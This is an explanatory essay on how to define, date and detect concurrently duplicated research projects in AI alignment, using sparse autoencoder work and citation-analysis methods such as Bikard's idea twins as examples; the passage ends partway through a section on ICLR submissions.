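# Measuring concurrent duplication of work in alignment research

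## What concurrent duplication is

In December 2024, Noa Nabeshima's *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* described a new way to train sparse autoencoders, which are tools for studying the internals of AI models. A week later, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda presented essentially the same design, which they had developed independently, under the same name in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. Projects like these are concurrent duplicates, meaning that different teams took up the same problem with essentially the same approach, and each began before it knew of the other.

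Historians and sociologists have collected cases like this for more than a century, usually calling them simultaneous or multiple discovery. The standard example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed independently. When one team publishes first, researchers say it has "scooped" the team still at work.

### Alignment research and how it reaches the public

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. Some alignment researchers work on training methods, others design tests for deception and other unwanted behaviour, and others work on interpretability, which tries to understand a model by examining its internal computations. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is a joint paper by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues that grew out of the two December posts. They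 write that a better view of a model's internals could improve safety by helping developers identify failure modes and verify intended behaviour, and that the same knowledge may speed up the development of language models in general.

Some of the work comes out as preprints, which are full papers that authors put online before peer review or instead of it. Shorter and rougher pieces go on two forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where readers can comment on them. Some laboratories run their own research pages, such as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, and conferences publish peer-reviewed papers some months later. The seventeen references in Nabeshima's post are seven preprints, four forum posts, three Transformer Circuits pages, one conference paper, one article from the online journal Distill, and one paper its author had not yet published.

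A single idea can also pass through several of these places. The Matryoshka design appeared in forum posts in December 2024 and in a joint preprint in March 2025, and Bussmann and colleagues then published it as one paper in the 2025 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. A search of only those proceedings would have found no duplicate.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

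A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, its activations. These are hard to read directly, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites each list as a longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. If $x$ is the list of activations, the SAE's encoder and decoder compute

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{enc}x + b^{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{dec}f(x) + b^{dec}$$

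where training sets the values of $W$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ is a function that keeps the entries of $f(x)$ non-negative and mostly zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while it holds down the number of active entries. Researchers call those entries latents or features, and hope that each one stands for a concept a person would recognise. Nabeshima worked with a small model of children's stories that has 768 activations at each point; the large SAEs had about 25,000 latents, with averages of 15, 30 or 60 active at a time. One latent, in a smaller SAE, responded to "she", "girl" and female names. SAEs are expensive to train, as Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, especially when a project needs several sizes, so a duplicated SAE project uses up computing time as well as working time.

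Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In a common version, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and subtracts the average activations for the rude prompts from those for the polite ones to get a vector $v$. At a chosen layer, the researcher then replaces the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and checks whether the text becomes more polite. Steering overlaps with SAEs because each SAE latent has its own direction in the decoder, which a researcher can use as a steering vector.

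### Three tests

Two projects by different teams count as concurrent duplicates if they meet three conditions. Both address the same problem with essentially the same approach. Their first public dates fall within a short window, whose length the investigator has to choose and state. And neither team knew of the other's project when it began its own.

Suppose two groups post papers on steering in the same week of May. One group wants a chatbot to refuse fewer harmless requests, and the other measures how much steering damages a model's arithmetic. A keyword search would return both papers, and their reference lists would overlap heavily. But the papers share only a topic, and neither group did the other's work, so this isn't duplication.

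Suppose a laboratory posts its refusal method in January, and in March a second group, having read the post, tries the method on a larger model. The two projects share a problem and an approach and are close in time, but the second is a follow-up because it started from a public result.

A late rediscovery is not concurrent duplication, because the two pieces of work are too far apart in time. For example, an engineer in speech recognition might publish a training trick in 2011, and an alignment researcher who has never heard of it might post the same trick in 2025. Effort is still lost, but a better literature search would have turned up the 2011 paper, whereas no search can find a project that nobody has made public yet.

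Finally, one team may submit the same paper to a workshop in June and to a conference in October, with a new title and an extra author. Software that compares texts will rank this pair as more similar than nearly any pair of true duplicates. It is not concurrent duplication, because both papers describe one project and the team knew about both.

The knowledge test applies when a project starts, not when it is published. The two Matryoshka projects count as concurrent duplication even though the second team had seen the first team's post before releasing its own. The teams may also have read each other's earlier papers, and both may be building on the same older idea. Rumours are harder to classify, because a remark at a workshop that another laboratory "is doing something similar" can change a project without stopping it, and papers seldom record such remarks.

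The length of the time window can determine whether two discoveries count as concurrent. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) traces one classification of tilings of the plane from Kepler in 1619 to a French publication in 1887, then to Duncan Sommerville in 1905 and Alfredo Andreini in 1907. Whitty treats the last two as simultaneous. They would count as concurrent under a three-year window but not under a six-month one.

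### Merton's argument, and whether the discoveries are the same

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known reason to expect duplicates. He called a discovery that several people make independently a multiple, and one that only one person makes a singleton. *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961) argues that multiples are the normal case in science and that singletons are the exceptions that need explaining.

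Much of what Henry Cavendish discovered remained unknown after his death, and other scientists found it again, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes. The rediscoveries suggest that these results depended on circumstances the discoverers shared rather than on Cavendish's particular mind. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argues that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. He also proposes that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that more than one person would make them independently, including those that look like singletons. A multiple can look like a singleton because a researcher who finds the answer already in print will often drop the project, leaving only one discoverer on record.

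The modest version of this is well supported. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in 1922, and Merton observed that the idea of multiples had itself been rediscovered repeatedly, by Macaulay, Engels and Einstein among others. The larger version is harder to assess, since any singleton may be a multiple that somebody cut short. Merton himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible" in a passage that Whitty quotes. He also conceded that the inevitability holds only under conditions that nobody has pinned down, and that historians ordinarily know only which scientists solved a problem, not how many others were trying. The argument is therefore a reason to look for duplicates, but it doesn't establish how often they occur.

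It does suggest where rates should be high. Whitty cites the graph theorist Frank Harary, who thought independent discovery was probably more the rule than the exception in a field growing as fast as his. Whitty adds that a new area draws in many clever newcomers, who uncover the same basic truths for themselves. But when a proof needs advanced techniques, few people can use them, and those people tend to coordinate. Work on SAEs looks closer to the first situation, because the basic method is simple and newcomers arrive through programmes such as MATS, which trains alignment researchers under experienced mentors and supported the second Matryoshka post. This is a guess based on resemblance, and a count could prove it wrong.

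Merton's critics argued that many of the multiples on the lists turn out, on close inspection, not to be the same discovery. *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, an INSEAD Knowledge article, reports that other scholars harshly criticized the 1922 list for being imprecise about what makes two discoveries the same. The article presents the conservation of energy, for example, as a simultaneous discovery, but Thomas Kuhn, whom Whitty quotes, held that it was "not really the simultaneous discovery" of anything. In his account, experimental and conceptual pieces emerged quickly and in some disorder, and the theory came together from them shortly afterwards.

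Whitty proposes working at the level of individual theorems, which helps but doesn't remove the problem. In 1954, Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported a central theorem about flows in networks. Anton Kotzig independently proved a restricted version in his 1956 thesis, and that same year Claude Shannon and his colleagues remarked that communication theorists seemed to have accepted the result without proof for some time. This could count as one, two or three discoveries. Apparent duplicates may also not be independent. The mathematicians behind Wedderburn's theorem on finite division rings were in close contact at the same institution during the critical period. The Bernoulli numbers are a stronger case. This very specific sequence appeared in Takakazu Seki's work in Japan in 1712 and in Jacob Bernoulli's in Switzerland in 1713, and the historians who examined possible contacts between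 the two concluded that the discoveries were independent.

Whether two alignment papers count as duplicates depends largely on how broadly one describes the work. If the description is "they improved SAEs", dozens of papers are duplicates of one another. If it is "they sampled the sizes of the nested groups at random during training", even the Matryoshka pair doesn't count, because the second team fixed the sizes in advance. "Essentially the same approach" has to mean something between these. A workable rule is to ask whether the central claim and the central mechanism match, and to ignore differences in settings, models and datasets. Judges will still disagree about borderline cases, so any count should be reported with the rule that produced it. The INSEAD article scores pairs of papers on several measures of similarity and lets each user choose a threshold.

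### How often, and at what cost

The frequency of duplication is the share of papers in a defined collection that have a concurrent duplicate. Measuring its effects is a separate task, which covers the hours and computing time the second team spent, what other researchers learned from having two results where they might have had one, and side effects. Merton, for example, blamed the value placed on originality for secrecy in the early stages of research and for a flow of premature papers that scientists publish to stake a claim.

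People often slide from the counting question to the cost question, as if a high rate were itself a measure of waste. A little arithmetic shows why it isn't. Let $n$ teams work on a problem, each with an independent chance $p$ of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$, and the chance that at least two succeed, which is what leaves a duplicate in the record, is that figure minus $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Consider two invented problems:

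| | Teams | Each team's chance | At least two succeed | At least one succeeds | One team alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 2 | 92% | 85% | 99% | 92% |
| Hard problem | 10 | 30% | 85% | 97% | 30% |

The duplication rate is 85% in both rows. On the easy problem, the extra team raised the chance of a solution by about seven points. On the hard one, the nine extra teams raised it from 30% to 97%, although the tenth team added only about one point. A funder who saw the 85% rate and paid for only one team per problem would lose few solutions in the easy case but most of them in the hard one.

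Merton made the same point without numbers, in answer to funders who wanted to eliminate "wasteful duplication". He granted that duplication may be wasteful on routine problems but said it need not be on basic ones. He also thought there must be a best amount of redundancy, beyond which one more team adds almost nothing, but admitted he could not calculate it.

The table leaves out any value a second success adds once the first exists. Published findings sometimes go unnoticed, and a second announcement makes others more likely to take them up. A second result may also serve as an independent replication, meaning a test of the same claim that does not rely on the first team's data, code or errors. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda saw their own overlap with Nabeshima's work this way. But separate teams can make the same mistake, as Merton noted, so their agreement is evidence but not proof.

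A low rate is just as ambiguous. It could mean that teams coordinate well or that they abandon overtaken projects before anyone else hears of them.

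## Choosing the papers and dating them

An investigator can identify a pair of concurrent duplicates only if the collection includes both papers and each has a reliable date. Missing papers matter more here than in an ordinary literature survey, because a paper looks unique if its duplicate is missing, and a collection with a random half of the relevant papers contains only about a quarter of the pairs.

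### Ready-made collections

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, assembled 6,442 papers to study how rarely AI safety and AI ethics researchers write together. They started with 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences (four in machine learning, five in language processing and three devoted to safety or ethics). Searching for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords reduced these to just under 12,000. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers whose titles and abstracts were mainly about safety or ethics. Of the 6,442 selected, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

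Roytburg and Miller tested the keyword search on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. It caught 91% of the safety papers, but its false positive rate for safety was 41%, so they added the language model. The model's decisions matched one human annotator's in 109 of 120 cases and another's in 113. If the keyword search's misses are independent, it finds both papers in a pair only about 82% of the time. That figure is probably optimistic, because the test papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. The published keyword list includes "interpretability" but neither "sparse autoencoder" nor "steering", so the search would have missed a steering paper that used none of the listed terms.

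Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compiled 3,550 papers on AI ethics and safety. The 1,770 ethics papers are everything in the proceedings of two ethics conferences since 2018, except talk and workshop proposals. No peer-reviewed conference deals only with safety, so they took 383 safety papers from an earlier systematic review and gathered 1,397 more from 35 organisations and individual researchers, up to 9 July 2025. They left out papers on narrow applications, such as safe AI for electrical grids.

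This set draws on the organisations' own lists, so it reaches beyond peer-reviewed work but depends heavily on whose lists Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consulted. The 35 organisations include Anthropic and Redwood Research, but the set probably misses work by unaffiliated students and recently formed groups. This is a weakness in a study of duplication, because Whitty expected newcomers to a fast-growing topic to be the ones rediscovering the same basic results.

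The definition of the field matters as much as the list of venues. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years, using a narrower idea of safety that centres on misalignment, misuse and loss of control. They found 2,182 safety papers, of which 761 were mainly about interpretability, 14 about scheming and deception, and two about control, which tries to keep a possibly untrustworthy model from doing harm. The scheme gives each paper only one main topic, so some control work may sit under another heading. Still, anyone who searched this set for duplicated control research would have almost nothing to compare.

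Silva and Oduro also found that the number of safety papers at these conferences rose from 34 in 2020 to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, so a duplication rate for the whole period would mostly reflect its last two years.

### What the collections miss, and how to fill the gaps

None of these collections covers forum posts, and they largely omit laboratory web pages. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because preprints have not passed peer review, and because authors often post a paper while it is under review at a conference, so it would count twice. They also saw no workable way to search all preprints without distorting their network analysis. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts because these usually lack useful metadata, and they acknowledge that their set may miss shifts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

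Those choices are sensible for studying how two communities relate, but they remove much of the evidence needed to find duplicates. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that some alignment researchers publish their findings mainly, or at least initially, on LessWrong. It also lists the reasons that researchers outside universities gave the AI professor David Krueger in 2023 for skipping the usual venues: everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or they were too busy.

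The references in alignment papers show the same habit as Nabeshima's Matryoshka post. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on alignment training partway through a model's development, cites an OpenAI blog post from March 2026, an Anthropic one from May and a LessWrong post from June. Their titles suggest that they cover closely related ideas. An investigator would want to check them for duplicates, but a collection of conference papers would include none of the three.

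A better procedure starts from the published sets and adds preprints, the two forums and the laboratories' research pages. The investigator then checks the work each paper cites and the later work that cites it, until few new items turn up. The investigator should use one written rule to decide what to include, and can test it on a hand-labelled sample from sources that weren't used to develop the rule.

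Next, the investigator groups documents into projects, which removes double-counting without discarding preprints. The four Matryoshka documents, for instance, become two project records, with the joint preprint and the conference paper listed under both. Without this step, the preprint and its conference version will look like the closest duplicates in the collection. No search will find projects that never became public, so only the people who worked on them can report them.

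### Which date to use

The date to record is when the project first appeared publicly in any form, such as a forum post, a laboratory page or the first version of a preprint.

Conference dates are too late and too coarse for dating the work. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set its 2026 submission deadline at 28 January and planned to notify authors on 30 April. If a team kept its paper private until then, the paper would appear at least three months after the team finished the submitted version. Papers at the same conference also share a date, so the gap between any two would be zero and their order unknown.

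Using the date of a preprint's latest version causes a different error, because authors can revise a preprint a year or more after posting it. The first version's date is the right one to use, but only if that version already contains the idea in question. Authors sometimes add a central claim in a revision, so whoever dates the paper has to read the first version. NeurIPS (2026), another large machine learning conference, lets authors post preprints while their papers are under review, and its handbook lists the date stamp as one reason.

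Forum posts make the biggest difference. Suppose team A describes a method on LessWrong on 10 January and posts the full preprint on 20 June, while team B posts a preprint of the same method on 5 April. (The teams are invented.)

| | Team A | Team B | Apparent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint dates only | 20 June | 5 April | B leads by 76 days |
| First public dates | 10 January | 5 April | A leads by 85 days |

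B is the team that could have read the other's work before publishing, but an investigator who looked only at preprints would ask whether A had copied B. The choice of dates also affects whether the pair is included, since with a limit of 80 days it would qualify by preprint dates but not by first public dates.

### The timing test

Dates can sometimes show that a second team did not start from the first team's publication. Let $g$ be the gap between the two first public dates, and let $D$ be the shortest time in which the second team could have gone from reading the first paper to publishing its own. If

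$$g < D$$

then the second project must have begun before the first became public.

The test can rule out copying but can't confirm it. When $g$ is larger than $D$, the second team had time to copy, but it may equally have been working independently for a year. These pairs need other evidence, such as dated code or the researchers' own accounts.

$D$ is hard to estimate because the time needed to read the paper, write code, train, evaluate and write up differs greatly between projects. Someone who already has a set of trained SAEs can try a new steering vector in days, while a project that trains dozens of large SAEs takes longer. A low estimate is safer, because one that is too high would count follow-ups as independent discoveries. The one-week gap between the Matryoshka posts is well below most estimates of $D$, which is consistent with the second team's statement that it developed the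 design independently.

An estimate of $D$ also goes out of date. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* discloses that its authors used AI, under their supervision, to generate ideas, run experiments and draft parts of the paper. This help should shorten the time it takes to imitate a result, though it is unclear by how much. A value of $D$ that was cautious in 2022 may be too large for papers from 2026.

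When two papers come out very close together, the short gap rules out only the public version of one as the source of the other. Alignment researchers also have many chances to share ideas through drafts, talks and conversations. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers have close friends, colleagues and partners at one another's organisations. A mentor who advises two teams can give both the same suggestion, and their papers may then appear in the same week. Peer reviewers also see papers early. NeurIPS and ICML forbid them to use ideas from a submission before it becomes public, but a reviewer could still break that rule.

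Publication dates can also mislead in the other direction, because they record when a team announced a result, not when it had it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before release. A company team may therefore finish first but publish second. A team that sees its result appear elsewhere may also rush out a short version within days, making the gap between publication dates smaller than the gap between when the two projects would otherwise have finished.

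### What the conference rules are for

A study could use a conference's definition of contemporaneous work as its time window, but the rules in force for 2026 differ more than their wording suggests. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, gives its definition in a guide for reviewers.

| Conference, 2026 | Work that counts as contemporaneous | How reviewers should treat it |
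|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Work published at a peer-reviewed venue within two months of the deadline, that is, on or after 24 July 2025 for a deadline of 24 September | Authors need not compare their results with it, and a missing comparison cannot be a ground for rejection |
| ICML | Work made public less than two months before the deadline of 28 January 2026 | Authors need not discuss it |
| NeurIPS | Papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 | It cannot sink a submission by comparison, but authors should still cite and discuss it and compare results where feasible |

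The conferences also have different rules for preprints. ICLR excuses authors from comparing their work with any paper that exists only as a preprint, however old it is. NeurIPS treats preprints and published papers alike. ICML tells reviewers to follow the custom of the subfield when they decide whether authors should have discussed a paper that has not been peer reviewed.

Each rule determines what reviewers may hold against a submission. The ICLR rule protects authors from losing marks over papers they could reasonably have missed, and the ICML rule limits which papers they must discuss. The NeurIPS rule is meant to prevent a rejection for lack of novelty when a similar paper has only just appeared. To prevent abuse, NeurIPS also gives submissions very similar to contemporaneous work extra scrutiny for plagiarism, and counts any paper that influenced the authors as prior work, whatever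 its date. This last provision is close to the knowledge test for concurrent duplicates. The other provisions do not depend on what the authors knew when they began.

The rules also measure the wrong interval for this purpose. They count back from a submission deadline, but a duplication study needs the gap between two first public dates. Suppose one team posts a preprint on 20 November 2025, and another posts the same idea on 10 December and submits it to ICML in January. The papers are 20 days apart, but the earlier one falls outside the conference's two-month window. If the earlier preprint had appeared on 5 December instead, and the other team had submitted in January but kept its paper private until 1 July, the work would count as simultaneous even though the public dates are nearly seven months apart.

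### How the window changes the count

Suppose a collection contains 1,200 papers whose first public dates fall evenly over one year. Each paper can pair with 1,199 others, which gives $1200 \times 1199 / 2 = 719{,}400$ pairs. If $w$ is the window and $T$ the length of the year, both in days, the share of pairs whose dates lie within the window is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{w}{T}\right)^2$$

This is about 16% for a 30-day window and about 55% for a 120-day window. The last column below is calculated for a hypothetical comparison method that wrongly labels one pair in 10,000 as duplicates.

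| Window | Share of all pairs | Pairs to compare | False duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4% | 27,300 | 3 |
| 30 days | 16% | 113,400 | 11 |
| 60 days | 30% | 217,100 | 22 |
| 120 days | 55% | 395,300 | 40 |

Papers cluster around conference deadlines, and in a growing field more appear late in the year than early. Both patterns put more pairs inside any given window than even arrival would. A paper from 3 January may also have its twin in the previous December. If papers arrive evenly, a collection that stops at the year's boundaries loses about 28% of the pairs that its papers would otherwise form within a 120-day window. Collecting papers for an extra 120 days on each side of the year, and using them only as possible partners, recovers these pairs.

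The number of genuine duplicates found also grows with the window. If the 1,200 papers included 40 real pairs, with no paper in more than one and gaps spread evenly between 0 and 200 days, a 30-day window would catch six pairs, or 12 papers, a rate of 1%. A 120-day window would catch 24 pairs, or 48 papers, a rate of 4%. Both rates would be correct for the same papers, so a duplication rate means little without its window. The 120-day window would also let in more follow-ups, since a second team would have more time to read the first paper and build on it. The most useful report gives the count at several windows, perhaps 7, 30, 60 and 120 days, and applies the timing test separately to each pair.

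## Finding duplicates through citations

A collection of 1,200 papers with a 60-day window produces about 217,000 pairs. That is too many to read, but citations offer a quick way to choose which ones to check. Two teams that take the same approach to the same problem tend to cite the same earlier papers, and researchers who later use the result tend to cite both teams. An investigator can measure both tendencies from citation records alone.

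### Shared references and shared citers

Bibliographic coupling is the overlap between two papers' reference lists. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the sets of works that papers A and B cite. Two common measures of the overlap are

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|R_A \cap R_B|}{|R_A \cup R_B|}, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{|R_A \cap R_B|}{\sqrt{|R_A|\,|R_B|}}$$

The Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared references by the number of distinct works in the two lists combined. The cosine divides the number of shared references by the square root of the product of the two lists' lengths. If A has 40 references, B has 30 and they share 18, the combined lists contain $40 + 30 - 18 = 52$ works. The Jaccard overlap is $18/52 \approx 0.35$ and the cosine is $18/\sqrt{1200} \approx 0.52$. A study with a threshold of 0.5 would keep this pair under the cosine and drop it under Jaccard, so the study has to state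 which measure it used.

Co-citation is the extent to which later papers cite two papers together. If $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the sets of later papers that cite A and B, one measure is

$$\text{co-citation rate} = \frac{|C_A \cap C_B|}{\min(|C_A|,\,|C_B|)}$$

If 25 later papers cite A, 20 cite B and 10 cite both, the co-citation rate is $10/20 = 0.50$ relative to the smaller set, while the Jaccard overlap is $10/35 \approx 0.29$. Irina Marshakova and Henry Small independently proposed co-citation analysis in 1973, so the method is itself a double discovery, as Bikard (2013) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*.

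The choice of measure matters most when one paper is cited much more than the other. Suppose 100 later papers cite A, only 20 cite B, and all 20 also cite A. The co-citation rate, which divides the number of shared citers by the size of the smaller set, is 1.0. The Jaccard overlap is only 0.20, because it can never exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. A Jaccard threshold of 0.5 therefore drops every pair in which one paper has less than half the other's citations, and many scooped papers are probably in that position. The co-citation rate can be misleadingly high when B has few citations. If only two papers cite B and one of them also cites A, that single paper gives the pair a rate of 0.50.

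### When each measure becomes usable

A reference list is complete on the day a paper comes out, so bibliographic coupling can compare two preprints that appeared yesterday. A pair's co-citation count starts at zero and grows only when new papers cite both. In a young or fast-growing literature that takes a while, and some papers never attract enough citations. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 36,113 submissions to the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2025 and found that only 12,831 were cited by another submission in the set. An investigator looking for duplicates among this year's SAE papers therefore has to rely on coupling, but could use both measures for steering papers from 2022.

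Coupling reflects what the authors had read, or at least what they chose to cite, while co-citation reflects how later authors grouped the papers. A high coupling score often means only that two papers share a topic, because authors in a small field cite the same standard works.

In the example above, suppose that 12 of the 18 shared references are works that nearly every SAE paper cites. Without those 12, the lists have 28 and 18 entries and share six, so the Jaccard overlap falls from 0.35 to 0.15. A less drastic correction keeps every reference but weights it by $\ln(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of papers in the collection and $n$ is the number that cite the reference. In a collection of 1,200, a work that 600 papers cite gets a weight of 0.69 and a work that six papers cite gets 5.3, so one shared reference of the rarer kind counts for almost as much as eight of the more common kind.

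Forum posts need separate treatment because many have short reference lists. A post whose five references all appear in a preprint's list of 40 has a Jaccard overlap of only 0.125 with that preprint, the highest score possible for a post of that length. Dividing the number of shared references by the length of the shorter list raises the score to 1.0, but that is very weak evidence of duplication if all five are standard works, so the weights help here too.

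Neither measure distinguishes concurrent duplicates from follow-ups, so the timing test is still needed. A team that extends a published method will probably reuse many of the original paper's references, and later work may well cite both papers together.

### Idea twins

The management scholar Michaël Bikard built the best-known automatic method for finding simultaneous discoveries. *Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) starts from an observation by Susan Cozzens, who had studied how scientists assign credit. Teams that make the same discovery have to share the credit, and this shows in how other researchers cite them. Cozzens examined the discovery of the opiate receptor, for which the field credited four teams. The scientists she interviewed described proper citation as a moral obligation.

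Co-citation alone does not capture this, since papers on complementary ideas also get cited in the same articles. Bikard therefore looked at where in the text the two citations stand. An author who writes "nested SAEs keep general features intact (A; B)" is treating A and B as equivalent sources for one claim. An author who writes "A trained the SAEs, and B used them for steering" is not. His thesis gives the first version of the method in full:

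1. He collected the 42,106 articles that 15 high-impact journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, published between 2000 and 2010.
2. He gave an identifier to each journal article in their reference lists, about 602,000 in all.
3. He formed every pair of those references that at least one of the collected articles cited together. He kept a pair if the two papers came out no more than one calendar year apart, had no author in common, and each had at least five citations from the collection.
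4. He calculated the Jaccard overlap of the two sets of citing articles and kept pairs above 50%.
5. A program searched the text of the articles that cited both papers, and he kept the pairs that always appeared side by side, for instance in the same parentheses.

| Stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| At least one article cites both | 17,050,914 |
| No more than one calendar year apart | 3,838,265 |
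| No author in common | 3,540,463 |
| Five or more citations each | 449,417 |
| Jaccard overlap above 50% | 2,320 |
| At least three citing texts that the program could analyse | 1,825 |
| Always side by side | 720 |

The 720 pairs contain 1,246 papers and represent 578 discoveries, because a discovery by three teams produces three pairs.

Bikard checked the list in three ways. First, he compared publication dates. The method only required the publication years to differ by at most one, but the papers in a pair were 1.8 months apart on average, and 267 pairs had appeared in the same issue of the same journal. Second, he used the related-articles tool in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The tool covered 669 of the pairs and ranked the two papers right next to each other in 42% of them. Finally, he asked ten randomly chosen discoverers how their discovery came about. Nine mentioned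 the other team's paper without prompting. The tenth, when asked about it, angrily said that the other team had stolen his idea.

That last interview shows the limits of citation evidence. Researchers who credit two teams with a discovery may not know whether one team had heard of the other's work, and Bikard heard several accusations of theft in his interviews. Other records, such as submission dates, sometimes help. One discovery on his list, about the immune system's memory of past infections, is credited to three teams. The first paper came out in *Nature* on 20 February 2003, but the other two teams had sent their papers to *Science* on 13 January and 11 February, so neither could have started from the published *Nature* paper. A conference submission date can provide the same evidence for a machine learning team that submits its paper before posting a preprint.

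The 2020 version applies the same idea to all of PubMed and produces 10,927 pairs. In his article for INSEAD Knowledge, Bikard lists four measures for each pair: the rate of co-citation, the similarity of the texts, the number of months between the papers, and whether a journal published them back to back. Clancy reports in the review *How common is independent discovery?* that the pairs are textually quite similar and close in date, and that many appeared back to back.

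All these checks measure precision, the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates. They provide little evidence about recall, the share of real duplicates that the method flags. Recall is probably low, and Bikard says he chose strict thresholds because he wanted a reliable list and did not need a complete one. In Cozzens's case, only 47% of the articles that cited any of the four opiate receptor papers cited more than one of them, so the discovery that inspired the method would probably have failed its 50% threshold. Clancy points out that the 2020 version also requires at least five citations to each paper and the full text of at least three articles that cite both. Nobody seems to know how many PubMed papers meet those conditions, so the count of 10,927 can't be converted into a rate.

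The method would need some changes to work on alignment research. The calendar-year rule accepts a pair of papers from January 2022 and December 2023, almost two years apart, so exact dates should replace it. The test for adjacent citations also needs more than three citing articles, because machine learning papers often list half a dozen loosely related works in one set of brackets. If two papers that share only a topic appear side by side in 80% of the articles that cite both, the chance that they do so in all of three articles is about 51%, and in all of ten it is about 11%. But few pairs of recent alignment papers share ten citing articles, so a stricter test would leave very few pairs to examine.

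### Comparing papers by what came after them

Bikard's method needs later papers that cite both members of a pair. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) loosen that requirement in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* by using the whole citation network. They give each paper an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar papers close together. They compute it entirely from who cites whom, not from the paper's wording as in a text embedding.

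A program starts at a paper and moves at random along citations from one paper to the next, many times over. From these walks it learns two vectors for each paper. The past vector $p$ reflects the earlier work that the paper descends from, and the future vector $f$ reflects the later work that descends from it. In *Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries*, their web page on the project, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn explain that training pushes the direction of a paper's future vector towards an average of its descendants' past vectors:

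$$f_A \;\approx\; \frac{1}{|D_A|}\sum_{k \in D_A} p_k$$

Here $D_A$ is the set of papers that lead back to A within a few citation steps. Two papers with the same descendants get the same future vector, and two with different descendants can still get very similar vectors if those descendants draw on similar earlier work. The method can therefore match two papers that few later papers cite together, and their citation counts need not be similar.

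The method was originally meant to measure disruptiveness, or how far a paper turns its field away from its previous course. The usual measure, the disruption index, is high when later papers cite a work without also citing that work's references. It goes wrong when two teams make the same discovery and cite each other. In 1964, François Englert and Robert Brout proposed the mechanism that gives elementary particles their mass, and Peter Higgs published an independent formulation weeks later. The index is 0.15 for Englert and Brout's paper, among the most disruptive 2.8%, and −0.27 for Higgs's, in the bottom 0.1%. Kim and colleagues instead use the distance between a paper's past and future vectors, and by that measure both papers score 0.96. The papers on which the two measures disagreed most all turned out to be simultaneous discoveries, which suggested searching for such cases directly.

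They looked for papers from the same year whose future vectors were nearest neighbours and found 18,417 pairs, or up to 36,834 papers. According to the preprint, the search covered about 644,000 papers in American Physical Society journals. The project page gives the same number of pairs for Web of Science, which covers 54.9 million papers from all fields, so the count can't be turned into a rate without knowing which is right. The physics set looks more likely, because press coverage of the published article also names it.

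Kim and colleagues then examined 80 highly cited cases by hand and judged 64 (80%) to be simultaneous discoveries. That figure overstates the method's precision for concurrent duplicates, because only 34 of the 64 were independent, according to *Scientists find a new way to detect scientific breakthroughs* in The Brighter Side of News. In the other 30, the same authors had split related findings across several papers.

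| Result of the manual check | Cases | Share of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent teams | 34 | 42.5% |
| Same authors, related papers | 30 | 37.5% |
| Not a simultaneous discovery | 16 | 20% |

Because the sample is small, the true share of independent cases among highly cited candidates could plausibly be between about 32% and 53%. Removing pairs with a shared author is easy and would leave 34 genuine cases among 50, or 68%. But the check covered only highly cited papers, whose vectors are based on the most data, so the thousands of less-cited candidates are probably less reliable.

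The method cannot reliably find discoveries that other researchers overlooked. It is weaker for papers with few citations or references, and it may miss parallel work in communities with little contact. These limitations all apply to parts of alignment research, which has many recent papers and much work that circulates on forums.

### Huang's search of ICLR submissions

Huang applied the method of Kim and colleagues to machine learning. The study covers all 36,113 ICLR submissions in a public dataset for 2017 to 2025, including rejected ones. Huang matched 27,843 of them to records in Semantic Scholar, an online index of papers, and downloaded their reference lists. The citation network contains only citations between ICLR submissions. In the end, 22,302 papers had usable vectors.

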